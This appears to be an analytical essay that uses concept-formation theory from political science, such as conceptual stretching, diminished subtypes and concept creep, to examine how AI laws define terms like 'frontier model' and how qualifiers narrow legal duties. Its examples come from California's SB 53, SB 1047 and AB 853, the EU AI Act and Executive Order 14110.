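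Sartori assumed that everything under a concept shares all of its defining attributes, but this isn't true of many useful concepts. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no single feature is common to all games, which resemble each other as members of a family do. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual “Stretching” Revisited*, warned that applying Sartori's framework too strictly to such concepts can lead scholars to abandon a category prematurely.

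Suppose, for example, that experts list six marks of a highly capable model: it writes working software, carries out long projects, solves research problems in biology, finds security flaws, persuades people and handles images. Six leading models each lack a different one of these marks, so no mark is common to all six models. A drafter who followed Sartori's rule would delete every mark that some model lacks, which would leave nothing of a concept that everyone found useful.

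The alternative is to require any five of the six. The European Commission uses a looser version of this method under the AI Act, weighing a list of criteria when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. But the method has a serious weakness for laws about danger. A model that is excellent at designing pathogens and poor at everything else would have only one of the six and escape the definition, although it might be the model the law most needed to cover.

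Collier and Mahon also discussed *radial* categories, which have a central case with all the features and variants that share only some. In the linguist George Lakoff's example, "mother", the central case is a woman who gives birth to a child, supplies half its genes, raises it and is married to its father. A stepmother has only some of these features, and a surrogate mother has others. Adding a qualifier to a radial category extends the word to cases that the central meaning would leave out, whereas in Sartori's scheme a scholar covers more cases by removing an adjective, as in going from "parliamentary democracy" to "democracy".

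"Developer" is probably a radial concept. The central case is a company that designs, trains, owns and releases a model, but one company may train a model that another releases. A law that simply covered "developers" would leave both unsure whether it applied to them. SB 53 avoids this by choosing one feature, training, and defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. This definition is clear, but it leaves out a company that buys a finished model and releases it without further training.

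### Adjectives that add and adjectives that subtract

By the 1990s, scholars studying the new governments of Latin America, Africa and the former communist countries had produced hundreds of phrases such as "tutelary democracy" and "illiberal democracy". Collier and Levitsky's *Democracy with Adjectives* (1997) sorted these phrases by how the adjective changes the meaning of "democracy".

Collier and Levitsky's "Democracy with Adjectives" starts from a minimal definition of democracy: fully contested elections, votes for all adults, no massive fraud, and effective civil liberties. "Parliamentary democracy" is a *classical subtype* because it meets the whole definition and has a further attribute. "Illiberal democracy" is a *diminished subtype* because it has elections but lacks the civil liberties that the definition requires. In the paper's illustration, Britain and the United States both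 count as democracies, and Guatemala, as it was up to the mid-1990s, probably does not. "Parliamentary democracy" picks out Britain from the two democracies, while "illiberal democracy" picks out Guatemala, which probably falls outside the definition.

Diminished subtypes can be accurate and useful. A scholar who calls a country an illiberal democracy makes a weaker claim than one who calls it a democracy, and tells readers what is missing. The risk is that readers will remember the noun and forget the adjective. The political scientist Bruce Bagley faced this problem with Colombia's regime of 1958 to 1974, which other scholars had called a "restricted", "controlled", "limited" or "oligarchical" democracy. He rejected all of these labels and classified it as a kind of authoritarian regime.

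The grammar of a phrase doesn't determine which kind of subtype it is. Collier and Levitsky point out that this depends on the root definition, which is the definition of the noun that the author started from. Some scholars had added to the minimal definition of democracy the requirement that elected governments have real power to govern. For them, a "protected democracy", in which the army keeps a veto over certain policies, is a diminished subtype. For scholars who kept the minimal definition, the same country is fully democratic. To test a legal phrase, a reader therefore has to define the noun on its own and check whether what the whole phrase describes still meets that definition.

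Early versions of SB 1047 would have required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause certain grave harms. If "assurance" means a guarantee, the phrase is a diminished subtype, because a developer could satisfy it while admitting that the harm might happen. But accountants use "assurance" to mean justified confidence, which comes in degrees, and they call a high degree "reasonable assurance" and a lower one "limited assurance". Under that root definition, the phrase is a classical subtype, and quite a demanding one. A critic who calls the phrase empty and an auditor who calls it strict may both be reasoning correctly from different definitions of "assurance", a disagreement the drafters could have prevented by defining the word.

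"Acceptable risk" passes the test more easily. A risk is a chance of harm, and an acceptable risk is still a chance of harm, so the phrase is a classical subtype. People who dislike it usually object that "acceptable" adds an attribute that depends on whose judgment counts. "Acceptably safe" is a diminished subtype if "safe" means free from danger, as the public often uses it, and a classical one if "safe" already means that the danger is low enough to live with, as engineers tend to use it.

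"Frontier model" is a classical subtype of "model", since every frontier model is a model, but it is harder to say what "frontier" adds. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) traces the phrase "frontier AI" through news and research databases and finds that around 2018 it meant something like cutting-edge AI, with no suggestion of special danger. In July 2023, a paper by Markus Anderljung and others reserved the term for very capable foundation models that might seriously threaten public safety. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum. They defined frontier models as those that exceed the capabilities "currently present in the most advanced existing models", which, read literally, excludes every existing model.

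American state laws use neither definition. They use training compute as a proxy for both danger and novelty. Sartori distinguished a definition of meaning from an *operational* definition, which specifies how to verify or measure a concept, and warned that replacing "social class" with figures for income, occupation and education would lose much of the term's explanatory value. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2025 will still be a "frontier model" under SB 53 in 2035, though by then it may be neither dangerous nor new. The statute follows Sartori's rule because it declares what it requires, but a journalist or legislator who reads "frontier model" in the ordinary sense will be mistaken about what the law covers.

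Collier and Levitsky describe two further strategies that lawmakers also use. The first, "precising", adds an attribute to the root definition, which changes the meaning of every phrase built on the noun. They caution against "definitional gerrymandering", in which scholars write a new definition each time they meet an awkward case. The second strategy leaves the definition alone and attaches the adjective to a different noun. A scholar who doubted that Brazil's institutions were secure could say Brazil had a "democratic government" without claiming that it had a "democratic regime". Similarly, SB 53 attaches "large" to the developer, so that duties can vary with a company's size without a second definition of the model.

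### What makes a concept good, and why people fight over some of them

Avoiding stretching is only one aim in forming a concept. In *What Makes a Concept Good?* (1999), the political scientist John Gerring listed eight criteria that scholars use to judge concepts, often without stating them. SB 53's "frontier model" does well on some and poorly on others.

| Criterion | What it asks | "Frontier model" in SB 53 |
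|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Does the usage match what people already mean? | Partly, since people mean the best models of the day |
| Resonance | Is the term memorable? | Yes |
| Parsimony | Are the term and its list of attributes short? | Yes |
| Coherence | Do the attributes belong together? | Fairly well, since more computation has tended to bring broader ability |
| Differentiation | Is the boundary with similar things clear? | Yes, apart from disputes about counting |
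| Depth | Do the cases share many other properties? | Less each year, as old models stay above the threshold |
| Theoretical utility | Does the concept help explain or predict anything? | Somewhat, since computation predicts capability loosely |
| Field utility | Does it leave neighboring terms usable? | It overlaps with the EU's systemic-risk category |

Gerring mainly argued that the criteria conflict and that no fixed ranking resolves the conflict. Adding a test of dangerous capabilities to SB 53's definition would give it more depth, because the models it covered would have more in common, but it would also make the definition longer and its boundary less clear. Raising the threshold every year would keep the term closer to ordinary usage, but a company planning a two-year project would not know whether its model would be covered. A scholar can settle such conflicts according to the research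 question, but a legislature has reason to put differentiation first, even if the term then fits ordinary usage less well, because its definition decides who has to pay a penalty.

Some disputes about a concept persist however well anyone defines it. W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that terms such as "democracy" and "art" express approval of a complex achievement, and that people who weigh its parts differently will keep disputing who is using the term properly. These disputes differ from vagueness because the parties disagree about central cases as well as borderline ones, and from ordinary ambiguity because the parties think they are arguing about the same thing. Gallie did not conclude that such arguments are pointless. Collier and Levitsky read him as showing that each rival standard deserves to be understood within its own framework.

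"Acceptable", as applied to risk, has most of these features. One person thinks a risk is acceptable when the expected benefits exceed it. Another thinks that the people exposed to it must also have agreed, and would reject a new model with enormous benefits if they had not. More precise estimates of the danger would not settle this disagreement. The FRONTIER Act adopts the first view by testing benefits against catastrophic risk. If the bill passed, a court would have to apply that view, but opponents would go on disputing it in politics, and a later Congress might adopt the other one. A better definition of "acceptable" would therefore not end the argument, though it could determine which side wins for the time being. Gallie's label can also be misused, because a drafter can call a term essentially contested to avoid defining it.

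### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam described a different kind of change in *Concept Creep* (2016). He examined six psychological concepts of harm: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice. All six had expanded over the previous decades in two directions. *Horizontal* expansion extends a concept to new kinds of cases. "Bullying" once referred mainly to what children do to each other at school, and researchers extended it to adults at work and to messages online. *Vertical* expansion extends a concept to milder cases. Researchers had defined bullying as intentional, repeated aggression against someone weaker, and later definitions relaxed those requirements.

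Haslam's vertical expansion, which extends a concept to milder cases, is often conceptual stretching in Sartori's sense, because those cases lack attributes that the concept once required. The two accounts differ mostly in emphasis. Sartori blamed careless scholars, while Haslam looked for social causes and suggested a growing sensitivity to harm.

His critics object that "creep" implies the earlier boundary was right. Perhaps adults at work always suffered in the way bullied children do, and researchers were slow to notice. The psychologist Mina Cikara argued in a reply that wider concepts can empower people whose injuries others had ignored. Haslam accepted that expansion has benefits as well as harms. He presented "creep" as a descriptive term, but few people hear it that way. The evidence for vertical expansion is mixed. When Haslam and colleagues later measured the emotional severity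 of words appearing near "anxiety" and "depression" in large collections of text from 1970 to 2018, they found that it had risen, the opposite of what they expected.

An experiment by David Levari, Daniel Gilbert and others in *Science* (2018) suggests one way vertical expansion can happen without a change of values. Participants looked at hundreds of dots, one at a time, and reported whether each was blue. When the experimenters made blue dots rarer, participants began to call purple dots blue. The same happened when the task was to identify threatening faces or unethical research proposals. Similarly, if serious AI incidents became rare, staff at an agency that receives incident reports might start to treat minor ones as serious while believing they were applying the same standard as before. A fixed number of deaths or dollars in the definition protects against this better than a word such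 as "serious".

Concept creep is easier to allege than to demonstrate. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that an event with 10 million deaths would clearly be a global catastrophe and one with 10,000 would not. SB 53 applies "catastrophic risk" to an incident with 51 deaths, which looks like a very large vertical expansion. In Sartori's terms, however, the California legislature moved up the ladder of abstraction openly, because it left out the word "global" and stated its own figure. Creep would occur if people then cited research about global catastrophes as though it concerned the events that SB 53 covers.

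### An application to the EU AI Act

Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, apply some of these distinctions to the AI Act's definition of an AI system. Drawing on Sartori's later work among other sources, they classify it as a *conceptual* definition, which lists a thing's observable features and distinguishes it from similar things. They argue that this is enough to establish what regulators have authority over, but not what they should examine. They also find the definition too broad because it covers any software that autonomously processes data to produce outputs.

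That second criticism depends on how they divide the definition into three attributes: some unspecified level of autonomy, the use of input, and outputs that can influence the surroundings. But in the act, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and they reduce inferring to using. The act's preamble uses the capacity to infer to exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Part of the breadth they object to therefore comes from their own paraphrase, although the definition relies heavily on "infers", and it would be hard to say whether that word covers a simple statistical forecast.

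As a remedy, they propose to define AI by features that don't change. They compare it to an octopus, which can alter the color and shape of its limbs but always has one head, three hearts and eight limbs. For AI, they choose a decision model, data and an interface as the constant features. Under these three headings they list nine issues for regulators, such as whether the training data represents the people affected and whether users know they are dealing with a machine. They developed the list from five interviews, more than twenty position papers and reports, and their own experience in the field.

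Tomić and Štimac call the result an operational definition, but it isn't one in Sartori's sense, because it doesn't specify a procedure for deciding whether something is an AI system. It is closer to an inspection checklist, and is useful as one because it directs attention to biased data even in products that the act classes as low-risk. But it would be no narrower than the act's definition. Permanent features are useful in a definition only if other things lack them, and a bank's spreadsheet that estimates each applicant's chance of default and rejects those above a cutoff also has a decision model, data and an interface.

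### Where the tools fit law badly

Scholars designed these tools for their own use, and they can revise a concept at will. If a definition of democracy misclassifies Brazil, a scholar can change it in the next article, and nobody has to pay a fine or cancel a project. But a company may have planned a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars around a statutory definition. It has a fair claim to rely on that definition until the legislature changes it, even if everyone agrees that another would be better.

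Legislatures also have more freedom than scholars to redefine terms. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that some statutory definitions deliberately extend a term beyond its ordinary meaning, while others narrow it. The pesticide law that lets an official declare an organism a "pest" extends the term. A political scientist who used a word this way would be accused of stretching it, but a statutory definition is public and courts will normally follow it. Problems arise when a statute leaves a term undefined. The institute points out that courts in many jurisdictions then look to the ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts had in mind. A judge deciding whether an undefined "assurance" means a guarantee would not be bound by the accountants' usage.

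Courts also have fewer categories than scholars, who could invent a phrase for Guatemala when it fit neither "democracy" nor "dictatorship". A judge can't rule that a model is a "diminished frontier model" with half the duties unless the legislature has created such a tier.

A legal term can also fail without anyone stretching it. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and initially set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. The definition stayed exact, but ordinary computers became faster, so more of them fell within a category meant for exceptional machines. The government had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The Institute for Law & AI calls cases like this "governance misspecification", where a definition no longer matches the law's purpose. Sartori's check would not have revealed the problem, because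 the term still had a clear opposite.

The largest difference between legal definitions and social science concepts is that the people bound by a legal definition have a stake in what it means. Most scholars who disagree about whether Chile was fully democratic in 1990 lose nothing if they are wrong. A developer whose model is close to the boundary of a law gains from every attribute a court adds to the definition of a covered model. It also gains from every attribute a court removes from the definition of an adequate safeguard, so its lawyers may argue for a strict reading of one term and a loose reading of the other in the same case.

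## What a qualifier does to a legal text

A *qualifier* is a word or clause that limits, grades or conditions a legal term or duty. It can be a single word, such as "material" in SB 53's "material risk", or a whole sentence listing exceptions. If a drafter deletes a qualifier, the remaining text is still a rule, usually a broader or stricter one. A company that wants to read "frontier model" narrowly and "adequate safeguard" loosely will base many of its arguments on the qualifiers.

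*Qualifier creep* is the build-up of qualifiers over successive drafts or laws until a term covers something other than what its purpose requires. The phrase is a descriptive label, not a legal doctrine, so no court will strike down a definition for it. It also does not appear to be an established term among people who write about drafting, who tend to discuss the wider problem of complexity, as *The Drafters' Dance* (Webb and Geyer, 2019) does. Like "concept creep", the label sounds like an accusation, and anyone who makes it has to show that the extra words defeat the law's purpose, not just that there are many of them.

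### Kinds of qualifiers

A qualifier can change which cases a law covers (its scope), how much the law demands (the strength of the duty), what must be proved and who must prove it (the burden of proof), or whose judgment counts. The table sorts eight kinds of qualifier by their main effect.

| Kind | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | "significant" generality (EU AI Act) | Scope: leaves out cases below an unstated level |
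| Knowledge | "foreseeable" risk (SB 53) | Scope, and the government has one more thing to prove |
| Causation | "materially contribute" (SB 53) | Scope, and the government must prove a link between model and harm |
| Outcome | theft of a model "that results in death" or injury (SB 53) | Scope: leaves out near misses |
| Time | "imminent" risk (Anthropic's draft bill) | Scope: leaves out dangers that are still remote |
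| Feasibility | "to the extent technically feasible" (AB 853) | Strength of duty: demands less where compliance is harder |
| Assessor | "as reasonably assessed by the developer" | Who decides |
| Carve-out | "does not include" lawful federal activity (SB 53) | Scope, and often the burden of proof |

The effect also depends on where the qualifier appears. In a definition, "significant" changes what the law covers, but in a duty to take "significant precautions" it would change how much the duty requires.

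Knowledge qualifiers differ in whose knowledge they concern. "Foreseeable" covers whatever a sensible developer could have anticipated, so a careless developer gains nothing by failing to look. "Knowingly" covers only what the company in question actually knew, which is harder to prove, and the company may benefit from not finding out.

Causation qualifiers can widen a law as well as narrow it. "Materially contribute" covers less than "contribute" but more than "cause". If a model helps an attacker with one difficult step out of twelve, it may have contributed materially to the attack without being its main cause. The Future of Privacy Forum contrasts SB 53's "materially contribute" test with an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. A developer could usually argue that a mass attack was an improbable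 consequence of releasing a chatbot, even if the chatbot helped.

A qualifier that names who assesses a risk can hand the decision to the developer, though it can look harmless because the standard stays the same. Under a law that covers "material" risks, a court decides whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death qualifies. If the law covers risks that are "material, as reasonably assessed by the developer", the court decides only whether the developer's answer was reasonable. Yes and no are probably both reasonable answers in this case, so the developer can choose between them.

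American courts generally expect whoever claims an exception to prove that it applies, so carve-outs affect who bears the burden of proof. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 excludes risks from publicly accessible information, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A developer that relied on the first exclusion would probably have to show that the information was already public. If the definition had covered only risks from "non-public information", the state would have had to show that the information was not public.

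### How conditions multiply

Suppose a definition has five conditions, and 80 percent of the events lawmakers care about meet each one. If the conditions are joined by "and" and are statistically independent, the definition covers

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

or 33 percent of those events. No single condition looks severe, yet together they exclude two thirds of what the law was for. To keep coverage at 80 percent with five independent conditions, each would have to admit about 96 percent.

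This result depends heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. Coverage stays at 80 percent if the same 80 percent of events meet all five conditions, but falls to zero if each condition excludes a different fifth of the events. Real conditions usually exclude some of the same events. For instance, a large risk is easier to foresee than a small one, so "foreseeable" and "material" probably exclude many of the same cases.

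If "or" joins the conditions, an event falls outside the definition only if it fails all five. If the conditions are independent and an event has a 0.2 chance of failing each one, the chance of failing all five is 0.2^5, or 0.00032, so the definition covers more than 99.9 percent of events. Changing one conjunction may therefore affect what a law covers more than carefully revising its adjectives.

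This model counts only the events lawmakers want to cover, which makes every condition look like a loss. Suppose there are also 1,000 harmless events, and only 20 percent of them meet each condition. With independence throughout, the figures are:

| Conditions joined by "and" | Wanted events covered (of 100) | Harmless events covered (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 200 |
| 2 | 64 | 40 |
| 3 | 51 | 8 |
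| 4 | 41 | 2 |
| 5 | 33 | fewer than 1 |

The second condition excludes 16 events the law is meant to cover and 160 harmless ones, a trade many legislators would accept. The fifth excludes 8 events the law is meant to cover and about one harmless one. With these invented figures, the first few qualifiers provide most of the benefit and the later ones mostly do damage, even though all five are equally well drafted.

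The model treats all events as equally bad, although the 33 that remain might include every true disaster or none. It assumes that each condition is clearly met or not met, which isn't so for vague conditions. It also treats companies as passive, although a developer that knows the five conditions can fall outside the definition by arranging its affairs to fail just one of them.

### The case against qualifiers and the reply

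A large part of the case against qualifiers is that they make a legal duty harder to enforce. When "and" joins the conditions, the government has to win on every condition, so the company can defeat the claim by winning on any one of them. The company also usually has better evidence, because the conditions concern its own model and staff.

Qualifiers can also mislead the public. People remember that a law bans something and forget the conditions, just as they can forget the adjective in a diminished subtype. Even close readers can omit part of a qualifier. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) for AB 853 described the bill's main ban as applying "to the extent feasible", but the bill's wording was "technically feasible". The missing word may determine whether cost is an excuse.

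Defenders of qualifiers reply that a law without them would cover things it shouldn't. Without SB 53's exclusion for public information, a developer might have to treat its model's ability to repeat a microbiology textbook as a catastrophic risk, which would leave its safety staff less time to work on real dangers.

Business groups often make this argument, but they sometimes add a complaint that conflicts with it. CalChamber, a California business lobby, opposed a 2026 bill on automated firing decisions because of its "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports. The usual way to narrow an overly broad definition is to add a word such as "material" or "reasonable", which is itself an undefined standard unless the legislature defines it.

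A qualifier helps a law survive a vagueness challenge only if it makes the duty clearer. Defenders also say that qualifiers help laws survive in court, and California's experience with its Age-Appropriate Design Code Act partly supports them. After the Ninth Circuit's rulings against parts of that act, the legislature passed a replacement that requires businesses to take "reasonable steps" to prevent harm to children. According to Mondaq's *California Legislation* (2026), the replacement also drops the mandatory data protection assessments that the court had found unconstitutional. If the replacement survives, the word "reasonable" may therefore be only part of the reason. The court also found "materially detrimental" too vague, even though "materially" is a qualifier.

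### The exclusion test and California's AB 853

Both sides are right about some qualifiers. One way to test a qualifier is to name a case it is meant to exclude, then look for cases it also excludes that the law should cover. If nobody can name a case it is meant to exclude, or if other words in the law already exclude that case, the qualifier has no evident use. If it also excludes many cases the law should cover, a narrower exclusion may leave out the harmless case while still covering the others.

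California's AB 853 is a good law to test this on because legislators added its qualifiers late and the additions are on the record. The law concerns *provenance data*, information embedded in or attached to a photo, video or recording that helps people verify its origin, such as a note that a particular AI system made it. From January 1, 2027, large social media sites, search engines and similar platforms must detect this data, let users inspect it and leave it in place.

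The duty to leave provenance data in place began without conditions. In April 2025 the bill required platforms to "retain any available provenance data", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By July it banned them from stripping digital signatures or system provenance data (the kind that doesn't identify a user), still without a qualifier, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). The Senate added three qualifiers on September 5. Under the enacted text, California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025), a platform "shall not, to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" the data, and the ban applies only to data that complies with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses said the September amendments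 "narrow the scope".

"Knowingly" passes the test fairly well. It is presumably meant to spare a platform whose supplier's software deletes provenance data without the platform knowing. It might also exclude a wanted case, a platform that never checks what its own software removes. But AB 853 separately requires platforms to detect provenance data, and a platform that detects the data on upload and then displays the image without it would struggle to claim it didn't know.

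The standards condition also has a clear purpose, since a platform can't be expected to recognize every private format, but the loss from it could be larger. If a leading AI company put its own watermark on billions of images and no standards body had adopted it, platforms could freely remove the watermark.

"To the extent technically feasible" is the hardest of the three. It was probably meant to exclude a platform that has to compress a video for phones when no available compression method preserves the watermark. Ordinary compression software can remove watermarks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026). "Knowingly" would not protect this platform, because it knows what compression does, so the feasibility qualifier is not redundant.

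Suppose a platform's old software discards a photo's provenance record when it resizes the photo. Engineers could make the software copy the record into the new file, but they would have to rebuild the system, which would cost $20 million. Lawmakers presumably wanted the act to cover this platform. Whether it does depends on whether cost counts in deciding what is "technically feasible", a phrase the act doesn't define.

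There is decent evidence that cost doesn't affect whether something is "technically feasible". The July version of the bill required camera makers to embed certain information where "technically feasible and reasonable", and the September version deleted "and reasonable". The California State Assembly recorded that two industry groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, then complained that the camera duties "remain commercially impractical" although the bill "now references feasibility". The groups evidently did not expect the phrase to excuse expensive work, though they may argue otherwise in court.

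A later law makes that strict reading harder to accept. The same phrase limits what AI developers must do to mark their systems' output, a duty that used to apply only to systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000, which took effect on September 30, 2026, removed the threshold but kept the phrase, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). If cost doesn't count, a two-person company must now do as much to mark its output as Google could.

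When the phrase limits a ban on stripping data from files, compliance is always technically feasible, because a platform can leave the file alone. Read that way, the qualifier exempts nothing from the ban, not even video that has to be compressed. To give it any effect, a court must take some of the platform's operations as given and ask whether the data could survive them. If the court takes compression as given, the qualifier works as intended, but if it takes the platform's existing software as given, almost any platform can excuse itself.

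Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, warned that the qualifier "technically feasible" could become an exception that "swallows the rule". He pointed out a real gap in the law, which doesn't say when to assess feasibility, so a platform might not have to adopt a better method that appears after it has built its system. His main example concerns detection: once somebody has removed the provenance data by taking a screenshot, a platform could say that detecting it is no longer feasible. But in the enacted text, the qualifier doesn't apply to the platforms' duty to detect. That duty covers only provenance data, which the screenshot lacks. Deleting "technically feasible" would not bring the screenshot under the rule, because lawmakers chose to regulate provenance data instead of AI-generated content.

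The EU AI Act goes further in explaining the phrase. It requires AI providers to mark synthetic content by methods that are effective and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the limits of each type of content, the cost of implementation and the acknowledged state of the art. This lets cost count in the providers' favor and ties the duty to current methods, but the Act doesn't specify how much cost is too much.

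AB 2713, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, has since rewritten California's platform rules. It keeps "to the extent technically feasible" and "knowingly" but moves the standards condition out of the ban. In the text that GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces, a separate clause states that the section "does not require a large online platform to take any action" on data that does not meet the specifications. Because the condition is now an exception, the platform may have to prove that it applies. The exception may also not cover stripping at all, because it only excuses platforms from taking action, while the ban requires them to refrain from it. A platform could then be liable for removing a private watermark, which was not possible under the 2025 text. Legislators probably didn't intend this, because the committee that proposed the new clause described its changes, apart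 from those about downloads, as "non-substantive".

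## Which models count as frontier models

Early definitions of frontier AI compared models with the most advanced ones at the time. For the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Unlike the Frontier Model Forum's definition from that July, this one includes the best existing models, and it is close to what most people mean by "frontier".

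A relative definition is unstable because each new release can change which models it covers. Suppose one developer has the world's best model in March and a competitor releases a better one in April. On a strict reading, the older model no longer matches the most advanced one, so it stops counting as a frontier model, although it could help somebody grow a pathogen as well as before. Reading "most advanced models" as the best five or ten would only delay its exclusion. Companies would also struggle to plan, because the status of a model that takes nine months to train would depend on what everyone else released in the meantime. These problems would matter in a statute with penalties, though they mattered little at a summit, where the definition only set the agenda.

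There is still a case for letting the class of frontier models change over time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that lawmakers worry about the newest models partly because nobody yet knows what they can do. Under American chemicals law, which addresses a similar worry, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps an inventory of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance missing from it is "new" and faces extra controls. Under a similar rule for AI, a model would leave the frontier class once regulators understood it, rather than when a competitor overtook it. But the law would still need either an official with the power to decide when a model was understood well enough or a proxy for familiarity.

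### Two definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden's October 2023 order defined the term "dual-use foundation model" twice. The first definition covers models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from data without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. A model that meets these criteria still counts if it has safeguards against misuse.

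Most of the order's definition relies on terms with borderline cases, such as "easily", "high" and "serious", and "substantially" in its example about weapons. The parameter count is the exception, but because "and" joins it to the other conditions, it could have excluded the wrong models. A model with nine billion parameters would fall outside the definition even if it were excellent at finding and exploiting security flaws.

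The second definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. It applied only to the order's reporting duties, and only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. An engineer could apply it using the training logs, without judging whether the model was dangerous.

The two definitions cover different models. A harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations meets only the second, while a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that could run serious cyberattacks meets only the first. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so all of them fell below the general threshold. The threshold was partly meant to capture novelty, since the first model to cross it would be a clear step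 beyond anything people had studied.

### SB 1047 and the change from "or" to "and"

California's SB 1047 borrowed the figure of 10^26 to define a "covered model". The version that the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The drafters included this second test to keep the law from going out of date as engineers learned to get the same performance from less computation.

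The drafters fixed the comparison to 2024 so that the class of models would not change with every release. The word "expected" also let a developer apply the test before training, although the developer then had to predict the result instead of measuring it. The comparison was awkward because no publicly known model had yet used that much computation, so in 2024 a developer would have had to compare its own model with one that nobody could test.

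Some companies and investors argued that the bill would stifle innovation, and the Assembly amended it repeatedly. The final text dropped the performance test and added a cost threshold, so a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

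When the Assembly added the cost floor, it excluded nothing, because training with 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million anyway. It would have begun to matter as computing became cheaper. If p is the price of one operation, the final text covers a model with training compute C only if

C > 10^26 and p × C > $100 million

The second condition starts to exclude models once p falls below $1 per 10^18 operations. For the chips in the earlier examples, which do 10^15 operations a second, that is a rental price of $3.60 an hour.

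The table shows how far the two versions could have diverged. It assumes, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given performance falls to a third each year, and that the price of computing starts at $2 per 10^18 operations and halves every two years.

| Years after the start | Smallest model covered, May 2024 text | Smallest model covered, final text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
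| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^26 |

On these assumptions, two texts with the same scope on the first day differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 after six years, and neither result looks right. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) found that developers had already trained at least 324 models above 10^23 operations by May 2025, so the earlier text would eventually have covered many ordinary companies. The final text would have exempted models more capable than any that existed when the legislature voted. The state agency that could reset the compute threshold from 2027 could not have prevented this by lowering it, because the cost floor would still have applied.

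The political scientist Gary Goertz explains the difference in *Social Science Concepts* (2006), where he argues that a list of a concept's attributes is incomplete without a rule for how they combine. Sartori's concepts have a *necessary-and-sufficient* structure, in which strength in one attribute cannot make up for the lack of another. In a *family-resemblance* structure, like that of Wittgenstein's games, attributes can substitute for each other, and in the extreme case any one of them is enough, so adding an attribute to the list can widen the concept.

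Both versions of SB 1047 had two tests for a newly trained model, but the amendments changed the structure. Goertz's distinction raises the question of whether one test is a fair substitute for the other. Performance and compute are fair substitutes because both are stand-ins for danger, and a model that is strong on either deserves attention. Cost is different, because a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations is no safer if computing was cheap that year. A cost floor makes more sense as a way to spare small companies, but then it belongs in the definition of the developer, where SB 53 later put its test of company size.

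### Risk, capability and compute

Robert Adcock and David Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) distinguishes four levels, from the loose idea behind a term to the figure recorded for one case. These levels can help locate where people disagree about definitions of frontier models.

| Level | What it contains | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people associate with the term | New, powerful and possibly dangerous AI |
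| Systematized concept | The one meaning chosen for the purpose | A model that creates a serious risk of mass harm |
| Indicators | Ways of measuring that meaning | Results on tests of capability; training compute |
| Scores | The result for each case | 1.02 × 10^26 operations, so the model is covered |

Risk belongs on the second level because these laws are about risk. Compute can only be an indicator. Capability can go on either of the middle two levels. The first definition in Executive Order 14110 makes dangerous capability part of the term's meaning, while a law concerned with risk would use capability as evidence of risk.

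People who criticize the same definition may be criticizing different levels of it. Those who say that a particular model trained with more than 10^26 operations is harmless are criticizing the indicator, and a better indicator might satisfy them. Changing the threshold would not help those who say that frontier AI laws ignore discrimination, because they are criticizing the systematized concept. Disputes about scores include whether to count a combined multiplication and addition as one operation or two.

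Adcock and Collier also warn that an indicator can be valid in one context and misleading in another. Their contexts are mostly countries and regions, but a fixed compute threshold can also become misleading over time. One of their remedies is to use a separate indicator for each context. The order does this by setting a lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences, because such models can be dangerous at a much smaller scale.

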